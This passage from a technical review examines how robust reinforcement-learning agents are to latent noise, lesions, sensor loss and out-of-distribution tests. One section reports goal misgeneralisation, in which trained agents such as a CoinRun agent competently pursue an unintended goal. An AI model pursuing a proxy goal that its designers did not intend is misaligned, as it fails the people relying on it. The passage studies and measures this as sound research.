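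The duration of the noise mattered as well as its direction. Adding noise only at the first step had no clear effect, probably because these policies recompute the internal state from recent observations at each step. An agent with a workspace might not recover so easily, because a corrupted cue can stay in its slot until the agent has to report it.

### Did the self-model make B2 robust?

Phua attributes B1's fragility to the direct route from its workspace to its actions, which lets any noise in the slots reach the decision unfiltered. But when B2's self-model is switched off, its action readout also takes the slots' contents directly, and it still tolerates far more noise than B1. A direct route is therefore not enough to make an agent fragile. Phua accepts that the self-model's compression cannot fully explain B2's robustness and treats that robustness as a property of the B2 family.

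B2's robustness may also come from its extra training in rating its own confidence. This training may have changed what the agent stores in its workspace, for instance by moving the states for different cues further apart. Such a change would remain after the self-model was switched off, as B2's robustness did. Two more groups of agents would test this, B1 agents with the same confidence training attached directly to the workspace and B2 agents without that training. If only the first group became robust, the training would be responsible.

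Phua ran some other controls in a pilot with five copies of each agent.

| Agent | Experiment | Where Phua added noise | L75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Main | Workspace | About 0.04 |
| B2, self-model on or off | Main | Workspace | Above 0.50 |
| B2 | Pilot | Workspace | Above 0.50 in three copies, about 0.167 in two |
| Workspace followed by an extra learned layer | Pilot | Workspace | 0.023 |
| Recurrent memory and self-model, no workspace | Pilot | Recurrent memory | 0.063 |

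One agent was given an extra layer to test whether any bottleneck between the workspace and the actions would filter out noise. It did not become robust. But the layer has 64 units and the workspace holds 64 numbers, so the network did not have to compress anything. The self-model's summary also has 64 numbers, but it varied along only about two dimensions. Adding a layer is not enough to make the agent robust, but a layer of only two or three units might be.

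B2's results were also less uniform in the pilot than the main experiment suggests. Two of its five copies fell to 75% at a noise level of around 0.167. That is about four times B1's L75, but only a third of the 0.50 that Phua reports the B2 family exceeded. The other three copies never fell to 75% within the tested range, so it is impossible to calculate an average L75 for all five.

Starting accuracy complicates the comparison further. B1 began at 100% and had to lose 25 percentage points to reach the 75% threshold. The agent without a workspace began at an average of 79.9%, so a loss of 5 points was enough. Its copies varied widely, with a standard deviation of 17 points, and some may have started below the threshold.

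A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent remembers the cue on 60% of trials and guesses between two answers on the rest, so that it starts at 80%. When it does remember, its state lies 0.027 from the boundary, as in the linear version of B1. Its accuracy is then

0.2 + 0.6 × Φ(0.027/σ),

which falls to 75% at σ ≈ 0.02. This agent has half the L75 of B1, although noise affects its remembered cues in exactly the same way.

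The agent with the extra layer had a starting accuracy of 87.9%. By the same reasoning, an agent with that starting accuracy that stored its cues as B1 does would have an L75 of about 0.028. The measured L75 was 0.023, with a standard deviation of 0.010, so the lower starting accuracy could explain most of the agent's apparent disadvantage against B1, though there is still no evidence that it is more robust than B1.

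One remedy is to set the threshold halfway between each agent's starting accuracy and chance. The threshold would then be about 57% for B1 and about 47% for the agent without a workspace. Even then, that agent's L75 would not be comparable with the others, because Phua added noise to a different set of numbers in that agent, and the agent could see the cues directly in its observations.

### Noise in weights and in planned actions

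The same amount of noise can have very different effects depending on where it enters an agent. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses tests of a simulated running robot with noise in either its observations or its actions. Noise in the observations did a lot of damage at both levels tested, 0.10 and 0.15. Noise in the actions did less damage at each level, but its damage increased more from 0.10 to 0.15.

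Noise in the weights also affects the agent differently from noise in the state. In the linear readout, noise in the state produces an error in the score with a standard deviation of σ‖w‖. Adding noise with a standard deviation of τ to the weights instead produces an error of τ‖z‖, which depends on the size of the state. Multiplying the state by 10 and dividing the weights by 10 therefore makes the agent ten times more tolerant of noise in its state but ten times less tolerant of noise in its weights.

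Researchers also usually draw weight noise once and keep it for a whole episode, so an unlucky draw can cause the same mistake whenever the same situation comes up. Fresh noise at each step makes an agent act inconsistently instead.

In *An Atari Model Zoo*, Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018) made an early comparison of this kind. They took agents trained on Atari games by seven learning methods and added increasing Gaussian noise to the weights of the convolutional layers, the part of the network that all the agents had in common. They expected agents trained by two of the methods to tolerate the noise best, because those methods search for good weights by making random changes to them. Instead, agents trained by A2C and IMPALA, which adjust the policy by following the gradient of the reward, held up relatively better, though there was no clear overall trend.

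Such and colleagues also had to account for differences in starting performance. In one version of the comparison, they left out three games because at least one method played them worse than random before any noise was added. In a parallel test with noisy observations, methods that learn a policy directly lost a smaller share of their best scores than methods that estimate the value of each action. But the value-estimating methods started with higher scores, so the ranking depended on whether one compared the share lost or the score that remained.

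A more recent test adds noise close to the agent's output. Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *CLAW*, trained a policy for Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, using videos that did not record the player's commands. The policy produces a "latent action", a list of 32 numbers with a total length of 1. The system then finds the most similar latent action in a small set of labelled examples and carries out the command recorded there. Ayalew and colleagues replaced the policy's output z with

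(1 − k)z + kε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and k runs from 0 to 1. They played 200 episodes at each level. Without noise, the policy collected an average of 4.46 pieces of wood. Performance declined smoothly as k rose and ended close to that of an agent acting at random, which collected 0.28.

Equal steps in k add increasingly large amounts of noise. Since all the stored examples have the same length, the search for the most similar one depends only on the direction of the mixture. Blending in a share k of noise is therefore equivalent to adding noise with a standard deviation of k/(1 − k) to the original output. This is about 0.11 at k = 0.1, 1 at k = 0.5 and 9 at k = 0.9. At k ≈ 0.15, the noise vector is as long as the latent action, so most of the curve covers very heavy noise.

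Ayalew and colleagues take the smooth decline as a sign that neighbouring latent actions produce similar behaviour. Smoothness alone is weak evidence for this. In the linear readout, each decision flips abruptly from right to wrong, but average accuracy still declines smoothly because the noise varies. The decline here would also be smooth if neighbouring latent actions stood for unrelated commands. Recording which commands replaced the intended ones would be more informative. Ayalew and colleagues have more direct evidence from another test, in which the nearest neighbours of a latent action mostly showed similar movements, even in scenes that looked different.

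### Noise with the shape of a real disturbance

Phua adds the same amount of noise to every number independently, but real disturbances often shift many activations together. In *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) tested how much this difference matters in a small network that classifies pictures of clothing.

They first recorded how a particular change to the pictures, such as motion blur, shifted the activations in one layer. They then added Gaussian noise to that layer with the same variances and correlations as those shifts. For comparison, they used two other kinds of noise with the same total variance. One matched only each unit's variance, and the other was the same for all units. They retrained the later layers on unaltered pictures with the noise in place, then tested the network on altered pictures. The table gives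 the percentage it classified correctly.

| Change to the pictures | Noise with matching correlations | Noise with matching variances only | Equal noise in all units | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 64 | 29 | 29 | 30 |
| Rotation | 63 | 31 | 30 | 28 |
| Black square over part of the picture | 78 | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Elastic distortion | 77 | 79 | 79 | 79 |

This experiment adds noise during training, so it does not measure how well an already trained network tolerates noise. Still, it suggests a limit on what we can learn from unstructured latent noise. The networks in the fourth column had learned to work with equal noise in every unit, yet they handled blur and rotation no better, or hardly better, than networks trained without noise.

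Matching the correlations helped much more, but noise based on one natural alteration usually gave little or no protection against another. Noise based on adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors, generalized better to other attacks. Ordinary training on attacked pictures worked better still, giving 74% accuracy against one standard attack, compared with 57% for correlated noise.

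In Phua's agents too, B2's advantage under latent noise did not appear to extend to changed task conditions.

### When noise provides a guarantee

Although random noise is a poor test for worst-case pushes, it can help to defend against them. In randomised smoothing, a system classifies many noisy copies of the same input and gives the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a push this vote can withstand. If the original classifier gives the leading answer with a probability of at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, and p is above one half, then no push shorter than

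R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.75) = 0.674.

The proof is based on the classifier that is easiest to overturn among all those that give the leading answer with probability p. This classifier is linear, with a boundary perpendicular to the push. After a push of length r, it still gives the leading answer with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R. Every other classifier with the same p does at least as well, so the guarantee holds whatever the shape of the network's decision boundary.

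For a linear classifier, R is exactly the distance to the boundary, which is why the numbers match those for B1. If an agent's readout voted over many noisy copies of the workspace with σ = 0.04, and the right action received 75% of the votes, R would be 0.027. Unlike the earlier estimate, this guarantee would also hold for a nonlinear readout with seven actions.

B1's measured L75 does not provide such a guarantee. L75 is an average over many states, some of which may be much closer to a boundary than others, whereas R requires a separate estimate of p for each state. B1 also acts on a single reading of its workspace, and the guarantee would apply only to a modified agent that votes. Even then, it would cover only changes in the workspace whose total length is below R.

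Voting takes a lot of computation because nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which classifies 100,000 noisy copies of each input and calculates a cautious lower estimate of p, leaving a 0.1% chance of a false guarantee. If the estimate is not above one half, the procedure gives no guarantee for that input. At this rate, certifying every step of one of Phua's 32-step episodes would require 3.2 million passes through the readout. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the guarantee would extend to only about 3.8σ.

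More noise can extend the guarantee to larger pushes, but it also makes the inputs harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified 67% of the images with σ = 0.25, and could guarantee a correct answer for 49% against pushes of up to 0.5. A push of 0.5 could change a single pixel value by half its full range. With σ = 1, they could guarantee a correct answer against pushes of up to 3 for only 12% of images, and ordinary accuracy fell to 44%.

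An agent also makes many decisions in a row, and a guarantee for one decision does not cover the whole episode. If even one decision has a small R, an opponent can change that action and send the agent into situations for which nobody has calculated a guarantee.

To test an agent against ordinary random noise, a researcher can leave it unmodified and estimate how often whole episodes fail. *CORE-RL* (2026) does this for several policies that control a simulated four-legged robot. It runs each policy for 10,000 episodes at each of nine combinations of state and action noise, then compares an upper confidence limit on the failure rate with a maximum of 5%. If 4% of the episodes fail, the upper limit is only about half a percentage point higher at usual confidence levels. The limit applies only to the kinds and amounts of noise tested.

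## When is a test out of distribution, and what does passing it show?

Lesions, smaller memories and latent noise change the agent but not its environment. In an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, researchers instead evaluate the intact agent under conditions that its training data did not cover. Studies differ in which conditions they count as "not covered", so passing shows different things in different studies.

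### Four things called out of distribution

Researchers use "out of distribution" for at least four kinds of change. The examples in the table are for an agent like Phua's, which has to remember a colour and an object type while it moves around an empty room.

| What is new | Example | What success requires |
|---|---|---|
| The random start | Another starting square, with cues drawn as in training | Doing the learned task without relying on memorised episodes |
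| The combination | A red ball, after training with red keys and blue balls | Handling colour and type separately |
| The state | A position that the agent's own behaviour never leads to | Choosing well in places it has never had to deal with |
| The rules, sensors or goal | "Turn left" now turns right, or the camera fails | A policy that still suits the changed task |

Phua evaluated trained agents on episodes with new starting conditions and cue assignments but the same task structure. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) would not call this out of distribution, because they reserve the term for test episodes from a different distribution than the training episodes. New random starts can still be a serious test. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues note that agents trained on a single fixed environment often fail when only the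 random seed for the start changes.

A new combination of familiar elements tests whether the agent has learned those elements separately. Suppose six colours and three object types give 18 pairs, and the agent trains on 12 that together include every colour and every type. An agent that has memorised a response to each pair will fail on the remaining six, but one that stores colour and type separately can pass. Passing does not show how the agent would handle a seventh colour.

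Whether a test is out of distribution (OOD) depends on the agent's training as well as on the test conditions. A different starting square is new to an agent that always began in the same place, but not to one whose training episodes began all over the room.

Phua measures the effect of changed conditions with the OOD gap, which is decision accuracy under training conditions minus accuracy under the changed conditions. Kirk and colleagues recommend reporting such a gap alongside the test score, because a gap of zero can mislead in two ways. First, an agent that guesses in both settings has no gap, just as damaging that agent would not lower its score. Second, the test may be easier than the training task in some respect. If new colours lower an agent's accuracy by 10 points and a shorter delay raises it by 10, the gap is zero despite the harm from the new colours.

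### States that no player could reach

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) was an early attempt to distinguish what a trained agent has seen from what it has not. The experiments used Amidar, an Atari game in which the player walks along the lines of a grid, scores the first time it covers each segment, and loses if it touches one of five enemies. Every game starts the same way.

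Witty and colleagues called a state on-policy if the agent meets it when following its own policy from the normal start, and off-policy if the agent does not meet it but another player could. They called a state unreachable if no sequence of moves leads to it but the rules of the game still determine what would happen next. An example is the normal starting position with one segment already filled in. A random pattern of pixels is not an unreachable state, because it is not a state of the game. They treated changes to the rules separately, as a problem of transferring what an agent has learned to a different task.

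To create off-policy states, the researchers let people or other trained agents play for a while before handing control to the agent under test, or made the agent itself take 10 or 20 random actions. To create unreachable states, they wrote their own version of the game, which let them change one thing at a time. In one example, filling a single segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth, even though it put the agent slightly closer to completing the level. When they filled a few segments or moved the player's starting position, the agent mostly stood still, and often the episode ended before it had covered any segments.

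A low score in an altered game might mean only that the altered game is harder, so Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent in each altered condition. The agent trained with the player's position changed earned 90% of the original agent's normal reward, and the one trained with segments filled in earned 77%, so both conditions were clearly playable. The agent trained with some of the enemies removed earned only 14%. Amidar is unlikely to be harder with fewer enemies, so the training probably went badly. A control agent can show that a certain score is possible, but a low score from it does not show that the task is hard.

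Varied experience helped more than the other remedies tested. One agent took 50 random actions at the start of each training episode, which led it to places its own policy would have avoided. It earned nearly twice as much reward as the standard agent, both from states set up by human players and in the unreachable conditions.

### Are lesions and latent noise out of distribution too?

In one sense they are. Phua's agents learned from a solver's demonstrations, and in ordinary training every workspace slot held exactly what the agent had written there. A masked slot or a noisy number creates an internal state that those demonstrations never produced. (The B1 copies that Phua trained with workspace noise are an exception, since weak noise was familiar to them.)

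But the agent still sees the same room, with the same cues and the same rules. Write the internal state as

z = f(h),

where h is everything the agent has observed so far and f is the trained network up to the readout. Latent noise changes z directly. A change in the world changes h, and the undamaged network then determines where z goes. Tolerance of the first kind of change does not imply tolerance of the second.

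The agent in the earlier example stores +1 for red and −1 for blue, so its L75 is about 1.5. If it sees a dark red object, a shade missing from its training, and its encoder happens to turn this shade into −0.9, the agent answers "blue". Its high tolerance of noise makes this wrong answer more stable.

Changes in the world can produce unfamiliar internal states. Witty and colleagues compared their agent's last-layer activations with those from training and found that the agent did worst in the conditions where the activations were farthest from any it had produced before. But the encoder determines the direction of such a shift, so noise that is equally strong in all directions imitates it poorly.

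A lesion can also cause an ordinary out-of-distribution problem indirectly, because a damaged agent's mistakes take it to unfamiliar places. Witty and colleagues' method of handing over control could separate this effect from the direct effect of the missing part. A researcher would let the damaged agent play for a while, then have an intact copy continue from the same position. If the intact copy also does badly, the unfamiliar position is at least part of the problem.

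### Losing one of two senses

Designers can foresee that a sensor might fail, and one experiment seems to show that a workspace protects an agent when this happens. Maytié, Bertin Johannet and VanRullen (2025), in *Multimodal Dreaming*, built GW-Dreamer, an agent that learns to predict the results of its actions and practises in episodes simulated from those predictions. Its task is to move and rotate a shape until it is centred in the picture and points upwards. The agent has two sensory inputs, a small image and a list of numbers that describe the shape's type, size, position, rotation and colour.

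The workspace in this agent has no slots. It is a list of ten numbers that blends the two senses,

z = tanh(αᵥgᵥ + αₐgₐ), with αᵥ + αₐ = 1,

where gᵥ is the encoded image, gₐ is the encoded list, the weights α set how much each sense contributes, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1.

Maytié and colleagues first trained the workspace on randomly sampled scenes. It had to reconstruct both senses from z, whether z came from the image alone, the list alone or various mixtures of the two. They also trained gᵥ and gₐ to be similar when they described the same scene. They then froze the workspace, set both weights to 0.5 and trained the rest of the agent.

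After training, they froze all the weights and removed either the image or the list. GW-Dreamer's return stayed close to its original level. So did that of a simpler agent with the same workspace but no practice in simulation, which suggests that the ability to simulate does not explain the result. The returns of three comparison agents without a workspace fell sharply. Each result is an average over ten trials in one simple environment.

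The experimenters had also adjusted the workspace to compensate for the missing input, setting αᵥ to 0 and αₐ to 1 when they removed the image, and the reverse when they removed the list. Suppose that one of the ten numbers is 1 in both gᵥ and gₐ. In normal operation, the workspace holds tanh(1), or 0.76. With the image gone and the weights reset, it still holds 0.76, so the policy receives the same value. Without the reset, and with zeros in place of the encoded image, it would hold tanh(0.5), or 0.46. The encoder might also turn a blank image into something other than zeros, which would add misleading information.

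Because of the reset, the agent did not have to work out that a sense had failed, or which one. The comparison agents received no such help, and their training had not prepared them to act on one sense. The workspace agents therefore differed from the others in their architecture, their training and the help the experimenters gave them during the test. To find out how much the architecture contributed, one could run GW-Dreamer without the reset, and train a comparison agent with one sense blanked at random and a signal that identifies the missing sense.

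Whether this test was OOD depends on which part of the agent is meant. The policy had never acted on a single sense, but the workspace had been trained with one sense from the beginning and kept the policy's input familiar. This is a sensible way to prepare for an expected failure, and the policy needed no retraining. The result doesn't show that a workspace helps with losses its designers did not prepare for. The task was also favourable, because the image and the list both reveal the shape's position and rotation. If only the image had shown the rotation, the agent could not have recovered it from the list, whatever its weights.

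### A workspace that chooses its own source

A follow-up removes the need to reset the weights by hand. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, added a small network that sets the weights for each input. It first blends all the senses equally and computes a list of numbers q, the query, from the blend. It then computes a similar list kᵢ, the key, from each sense. The score of a sense is kᵢ·q, the sum of the products of matching numbers, and the weights are

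αᵢ = exp(kᵢ·q) / Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·q).

With two senses that score 2 and 0, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12.

They tested this selector on classification, with fixed inputs and no actions. In one set of tasks, the system named properties of simple shapes from an image, a text and a list of attributes. They trained the workspace and the classifiers on clean data and froze them, then corrupted two of the three input types and trained only the selector. The selector has 4,544 trainable parameters, compared with 92,578 and 113,340 for two other systems that learned the whole task from corrupted data.

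The selector's training thus included the kind of damage it later had to handle. When the test used a different amount of corruption than training did, every system performed poorly, although the selector did better than the others at most of the unfamiliar levels.

Another of their tests does involve something new. During the selector's training, Bertin-Johannet and colleagues always corrupted one particular sense, so the selector could have learned to ignore it every time. In the test, that sense was sometimes the only clean one. Accuracy fell by less than 5%, so the selector must have learned something about what corrupted inputs look like, whichever sense they come from. In the terms of the table above, this is a new combination, because the selector had been trained on clean inputs and on this sense, but never on clean inputs from this sense.

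These results do not yet show that GW-Dreamer could work without the manual reset. An agent would have to choose a source at every step, and a wrong choice would affect what it observed next.

### Easier games that trained agents fail

An agent may do badly in a changed game because the change made the game harder. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried to rule this out by using modified Atari games that were easier, or at least no harder, than the originals. In one version of Freeway the cars stand still, and in one version of Kangaroo the enemies are gone.

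Agents trained by six learning methods were tested on one variation of each of 15 games. Those trained with IMPALA coped best, but they still lost more than half of their performance on 10 of the games. About 130 people each played one game and its variation, and average human scores were higher on the variation for 13 of the 15 games.

The comparison with people is limited because they could keep learning as they played, while the agents' weights were frozen. Participants practised the original game, played it for another 15 minutes and then played the variation for 15 minutes. Their results are good evidence that the variations are not harder to play than the original, but they do not show how well a person would do without any chance to adapt.

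An agent can also play well despite a large drop in score. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an expert human scores 1, the average drop over a wider set of variations ranged from 0.5 for IMPALA to 1.4 for the methods whose scores fell most. IMPALA still scored above the expert level on average after its drop.

The variation of Pong shows how an agent can succeed for the wrong reason. The computer's paddle moves up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good clue to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents learn to rely on this clue. In the changed game, the computer's paddle stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. This change would not hurt a player who watches the ball, but the agents' performance fell.

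Delfosse and colleagues conclude that trained agents rely on such shortcuts throughout. The evidence for Pong is strong, because the change removes one specific clue. In other games, the change may have disturbed the whole network by making the picture unfamiliar, as seems to have happened in Amidar. Agents that receive a list of objects and their positions instead of the raw picture help to separate the two explanations. Changes of colour hardly affected them, but most changes to the way the game works still caused large losses, so an unfamiliar picture is not the only problem. Agents that choose actions with decision trees, which are sequences of explicit yes-or-no tests, had the smallest losses, less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games.

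Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rebuilt more than 45 Atari games from scratch so that researchers can change rules they could not reach in the original software. The team used PPO to train three copies of the agent on each of 15 games, and most of the modifications lowered their performance.

They also warn that some modifications are not meaningful tests of generalisation because they change the best policy. For example, their software can turn a bonus into a penalty. If nothing on the screen shows this change, a frozen agent that does not receive the reward will keep collecting the penalties, however well it understood the original game. A person would notice the falling score and stop.

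Passing a test can be as uninformative as failing it. For example, Norton's Freeway agents that always moved up would keep their scores whatever colour the cars were.

### Competent, but at the wrong thing

A low score in a changed setting can mean that the agent can no longer act competently, or that it acts competently towards a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers call the second case goal misgeneralisation.

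Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent usually avoided the obstacles as skilfully as before, ran past the coin and went to the end. The rules had not changed, and the reward was still for reaching the coin. Training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go right" equally, and the agent had learned something closer to the second.

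We cannot distinguish this from lost competence by looking at the return. The table shows two imaginary agents, each playing 100 levels in which the coin has moved and is worth 10 points.

| Outcome | Agent that has lost its skill | Agent with the wrong goal |
|---|---|---|
| Collects the coin | 20 | 20 |
| Reaches the end without the coin | 10 | 75 |
| Dies or gets stuck | 70 | 5 |

Both agents have an average return of 2 points, but one needs to learn to jump and the other needs to learn what to jump towards.

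Langosco and colleagues therefore counted these outcomes separately. They also calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would touch it by accident. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, so even those trained with the coin always at the end of the level did not ignore it completely.

To find out which goal an agent has learned, a researcher needs situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. "Go right" therefore describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

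They also propose a formal test, based on two explanations of the agent's path τ. One supposes that the agent is pursuing some goal R, and the other that it is following some fixed rule d that need not serve any goal:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R), p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d).

Here η is the probability given to each goal or rule in advance. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the return is low but the path is more probable under the first explanation. In a small grid world, one agent walked to the goal's old location, and this test correctly identified it as goal-directed, with a probability above 99.9%. For an agent that got stuck after its starting point moved, the probability was about 7%. The calculation needs a list of possible goals and rules, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that it quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

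*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. This excludes an agent that moves right because its encoder cannot recognise a coin in the middle of a level. Behaviour alone may not distinguish this agent from one that can recognise the coin but moves right anyway, since both run past it.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use a more practical set of measurements. In one of their tasks, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. They measure how often the mouse finds the cheese when it is elsewhere, how often it goes to the corner in those mazes, and how well it does when the cheese is in the corner. If the mouse does well when the cheese is in the corner, but usually goes to the corner and rarely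 finds the cheese when it is elsewhere, that indicates a wrong goal. Low scores on all three measures indicate lost competence.

They also explain why ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place. Let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour, and scale the return so that it lies between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on levels where the goals call for the same behaviour and at most 1 on each of the rest, so its average loss in training is at most α. If training can end with any agent whose average return is within ε of the best possible, it can end with this one when α is no larger than ε. Suppose that levels where the goals call for different behaviour make up a share β of the test, and that the agent loses more than C on each. Its average loss in the test is then more than βC. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and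 C = 0.8, the agent loses at most 0.01 on average in training but more than 0.8 in the test.

In their experiments, mice trained on randomly drawn mazes did not learn to look for the cheese unless it was away from the corner in about 10% of the training mazes. In a similar task, with a dish in place of the corner, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of the training levels greatly improved behaviour in CoinRun.

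A smaller share can be enough if training concentrates on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. With this method, 1% was enough in the corner task. The method must first encounter or create such levels. It also needs a good estimate of the best possible return. In a more complex task with keys and chests, one version with a poor estimate did worse than ordinary training.

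If the two goals favour the same behaviour throughout training, no amount of training on the same levels will ensure that the agent learns the intended one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that when two goals have the same best policies in every training environment but differ sharply in another, a training method may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal if it guarantees only that the agent is capable and behaves optimally in training.

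It may not be clear which goal is wrong. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so choosing the gem counts as an error only because the experimenters say they intended it to seek the line.

Making an agent more competent does not correct a wrong goal, and can make the result worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a mistaken estimate of what is valuable. Improving the model makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome. Tolerance of internal damage does not correct a wrong goal either. A CoinRun agent that could lose half its units and still clear every obstacle would still run past the coin.

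## Does tolerance of one perturbation predict tolerance of others?

Engineers can test only a few of the things that might go wrong with an agent. An agent that tolerates noise in its memory can be expected to cope with a failed unit or a badly lit room only if agents that do well under one perturbation tend to do well under others. Phua's experiments provide little evidence that they do. B2 withstood more than twelve times as much workspace noise as B1, but high scores on the internal measurements that set B2 apart were associated with larger OOD gaps, meaning that accuracy fell further when conditions changed.

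### What Phua's correlations compare

Phua calls these measurements markers. The Global Broadcast Index measures how evenly the content of each workspace slot resembles the contents of the others. If sᵢⱼ is slot j's share of slot i's total similarity to the other slots, slot i scores

1 − Σⱼ sᵢⱼ²,

and the index averages this score over slots and time. For a complexity marker, Phua injects a pulse of noise into the workspace, records how the workspace changes afterwards and measures how poorly the record compresses. The marker is the result for correct trials minus the result for incorrect ones. The last marker is the type-2 AUROC of the agent's confidence ratings.

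The broadcast index alone correlated with the OOD gap at about 0.39, explaining about 15% of its variation. The complexity marker added 2 percentage points. Adding the AUROC raised the correlation to 0.79, or to 0.62 when Phua predicted each case from the rest. Phua also states that the three markers together explain about 37% of the variation. A correlation of 0.79 would explain 62%, so the 37% may refer to the predictions of left-out cases.

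Phua doesn't say what changed in the OOD condition or how many agents the analysis included. The only unfamiliar episodes Phua describes have new starting conditions and cue assignments. B1 reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of those, so if the gaps were substantial, something else must have changed.

The broadcast index also measures little more than whether an agent has four working slots. With four slots, the index cannot exceed 2/3, and B1 averaged about 0.65. With two slots, the formula gives 0 because each slot has only one other to resemble, and Phua measured 0.03. Phua set the index to 0 for agents without a workspace.

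That alone could produce the correlation, because agents that guess have almost no gap. If Phua measured the gap on the dual task, where agents without a workspace never receive the cues, those agents might score 14% in both settings, while agents with a workspace might score 100% in one and 80% in the other. A higher index would then go with a larger gap, although the agents with a workspace are far better in both settings.

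The AUROC has a similar weakness, as Phua acknowledges. It is about 0.5 for every agent without a self-model, so it mostly reflects whether an agent has one. Predicting left-out cases doesn't solve this. If Phua left out one copy of B2 at a time, the remaining copies still showed how large B2's gap usually is.

There is still a hint that B2 combines high noise tolerance with a large OOD gap, and Phua treats noise sensitivity and OOD gaps as separate kinds of failure. But even a clear reversal between B1 and B2 would be only one comparison between two architectures.

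### Causes that different perturbations might share

Tolerance would carry over if the same property protected an agent against many kinds of trouble. A wide decision margin could do this. In the linear readout used earlier to explain L75, the agent keeps its answer as long as its score stays above zero. Let m be the margin, and let aₖ be the amount the score falls for each unit of distance that perturbation k moves the internal state. The answer changes at a dose of

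Tₖ = m / aₖ.

If nothing else changes, doubling the margin doubles the tolerance of every perturbation.

Redundancy can also protect against more than one kind of perturbation. An agent that stores a cue in four places and averages the copies can lose one and still answer correctly. Averaging also halves the effect of independent noise in the copies. But redundancy doesn't help when all the copies change together. If the encoder mistakes a dark red object for a blue one, all four copies will be wrong.

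Some recurrent networks correct errors by pulling their state back towards a stored pattern. If each step halves the error, only a sixteenth remains after four steps, whatever caused it. If a disturbance pushes the state by the same amount b at every step, the error settles at 2b instead. The correction can also increase the error. If the correct pattern is "red" but a push carries the state closer to "blue", the network pulls it further towards "blue".

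Some training methods help against several perturbations. *Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (2025) tested a method that favours predictable behaviour on six simulated locomotion tasks. Averaged over the tasks, it outperformed all the comparison methods under action noise, changes in body mass and small amounts of observation noise. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested a related method, which encourages consistent actions, against the same three kinds of disturbance on eight tasks. It outperformed SAC, a standard learning method, under action noise at several strengths. But it also seemed to improve learning of the undisturbed tasks, so part of its advantage may come from better performance before any disturbance was added.

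Training on more diverse data can also make policies more robust to several types of change. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for robot policies that follow verbal instructions, found this effect consistently.

### Why a wide margin may not be enough

The main argument against transfer also follows from the formula for Tₖ, since aₖ differs between perturbations. Each perturbation moves the state in its own directions, and an agent may be sensitive to some directions but not others. The ranking of the two agents below would reverse depending on which perturbation was tested.

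| | Margin | Fall in score per unit of noise | Fall in score per unit of dimming | Noise tolerated | Dimming tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A simple model shows how strong the correlation between tolerances should be. Taking logarithms gives log Tₖ = log m − log aₖ. Suppose that log m varies between agents with variance Vₘ, and that the logarithms of the two sensitivities vary independently, each with variance Vₐ. The correlation between the logarithms of the two tolerances is then

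Vₘ / (Vₘ + Vₐ).

If margins and sensitivities vary equally, the correlation is 0.5. If the sensitivities have four times the variance of the margins, it is 0.2.

The correlation between tolerances of different perturbations therefore depends on which agents the researcher compares. Twenty well-trained copies of one architecture may have similar margins, and their tolerances will then be only weakly correlated. Adding twenty poorly trained copies with narrow margins would produce a strong correlation. Tolerances should also correlate more strongly when the perturbations move the state in similar directions, because an agent's sensitivities to them are then no longer independent.

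This account fits the image classifiers of Preble and colleagues, in which protection against one natural alteration rarely extended to another.

### Policies trained to resist an attacker

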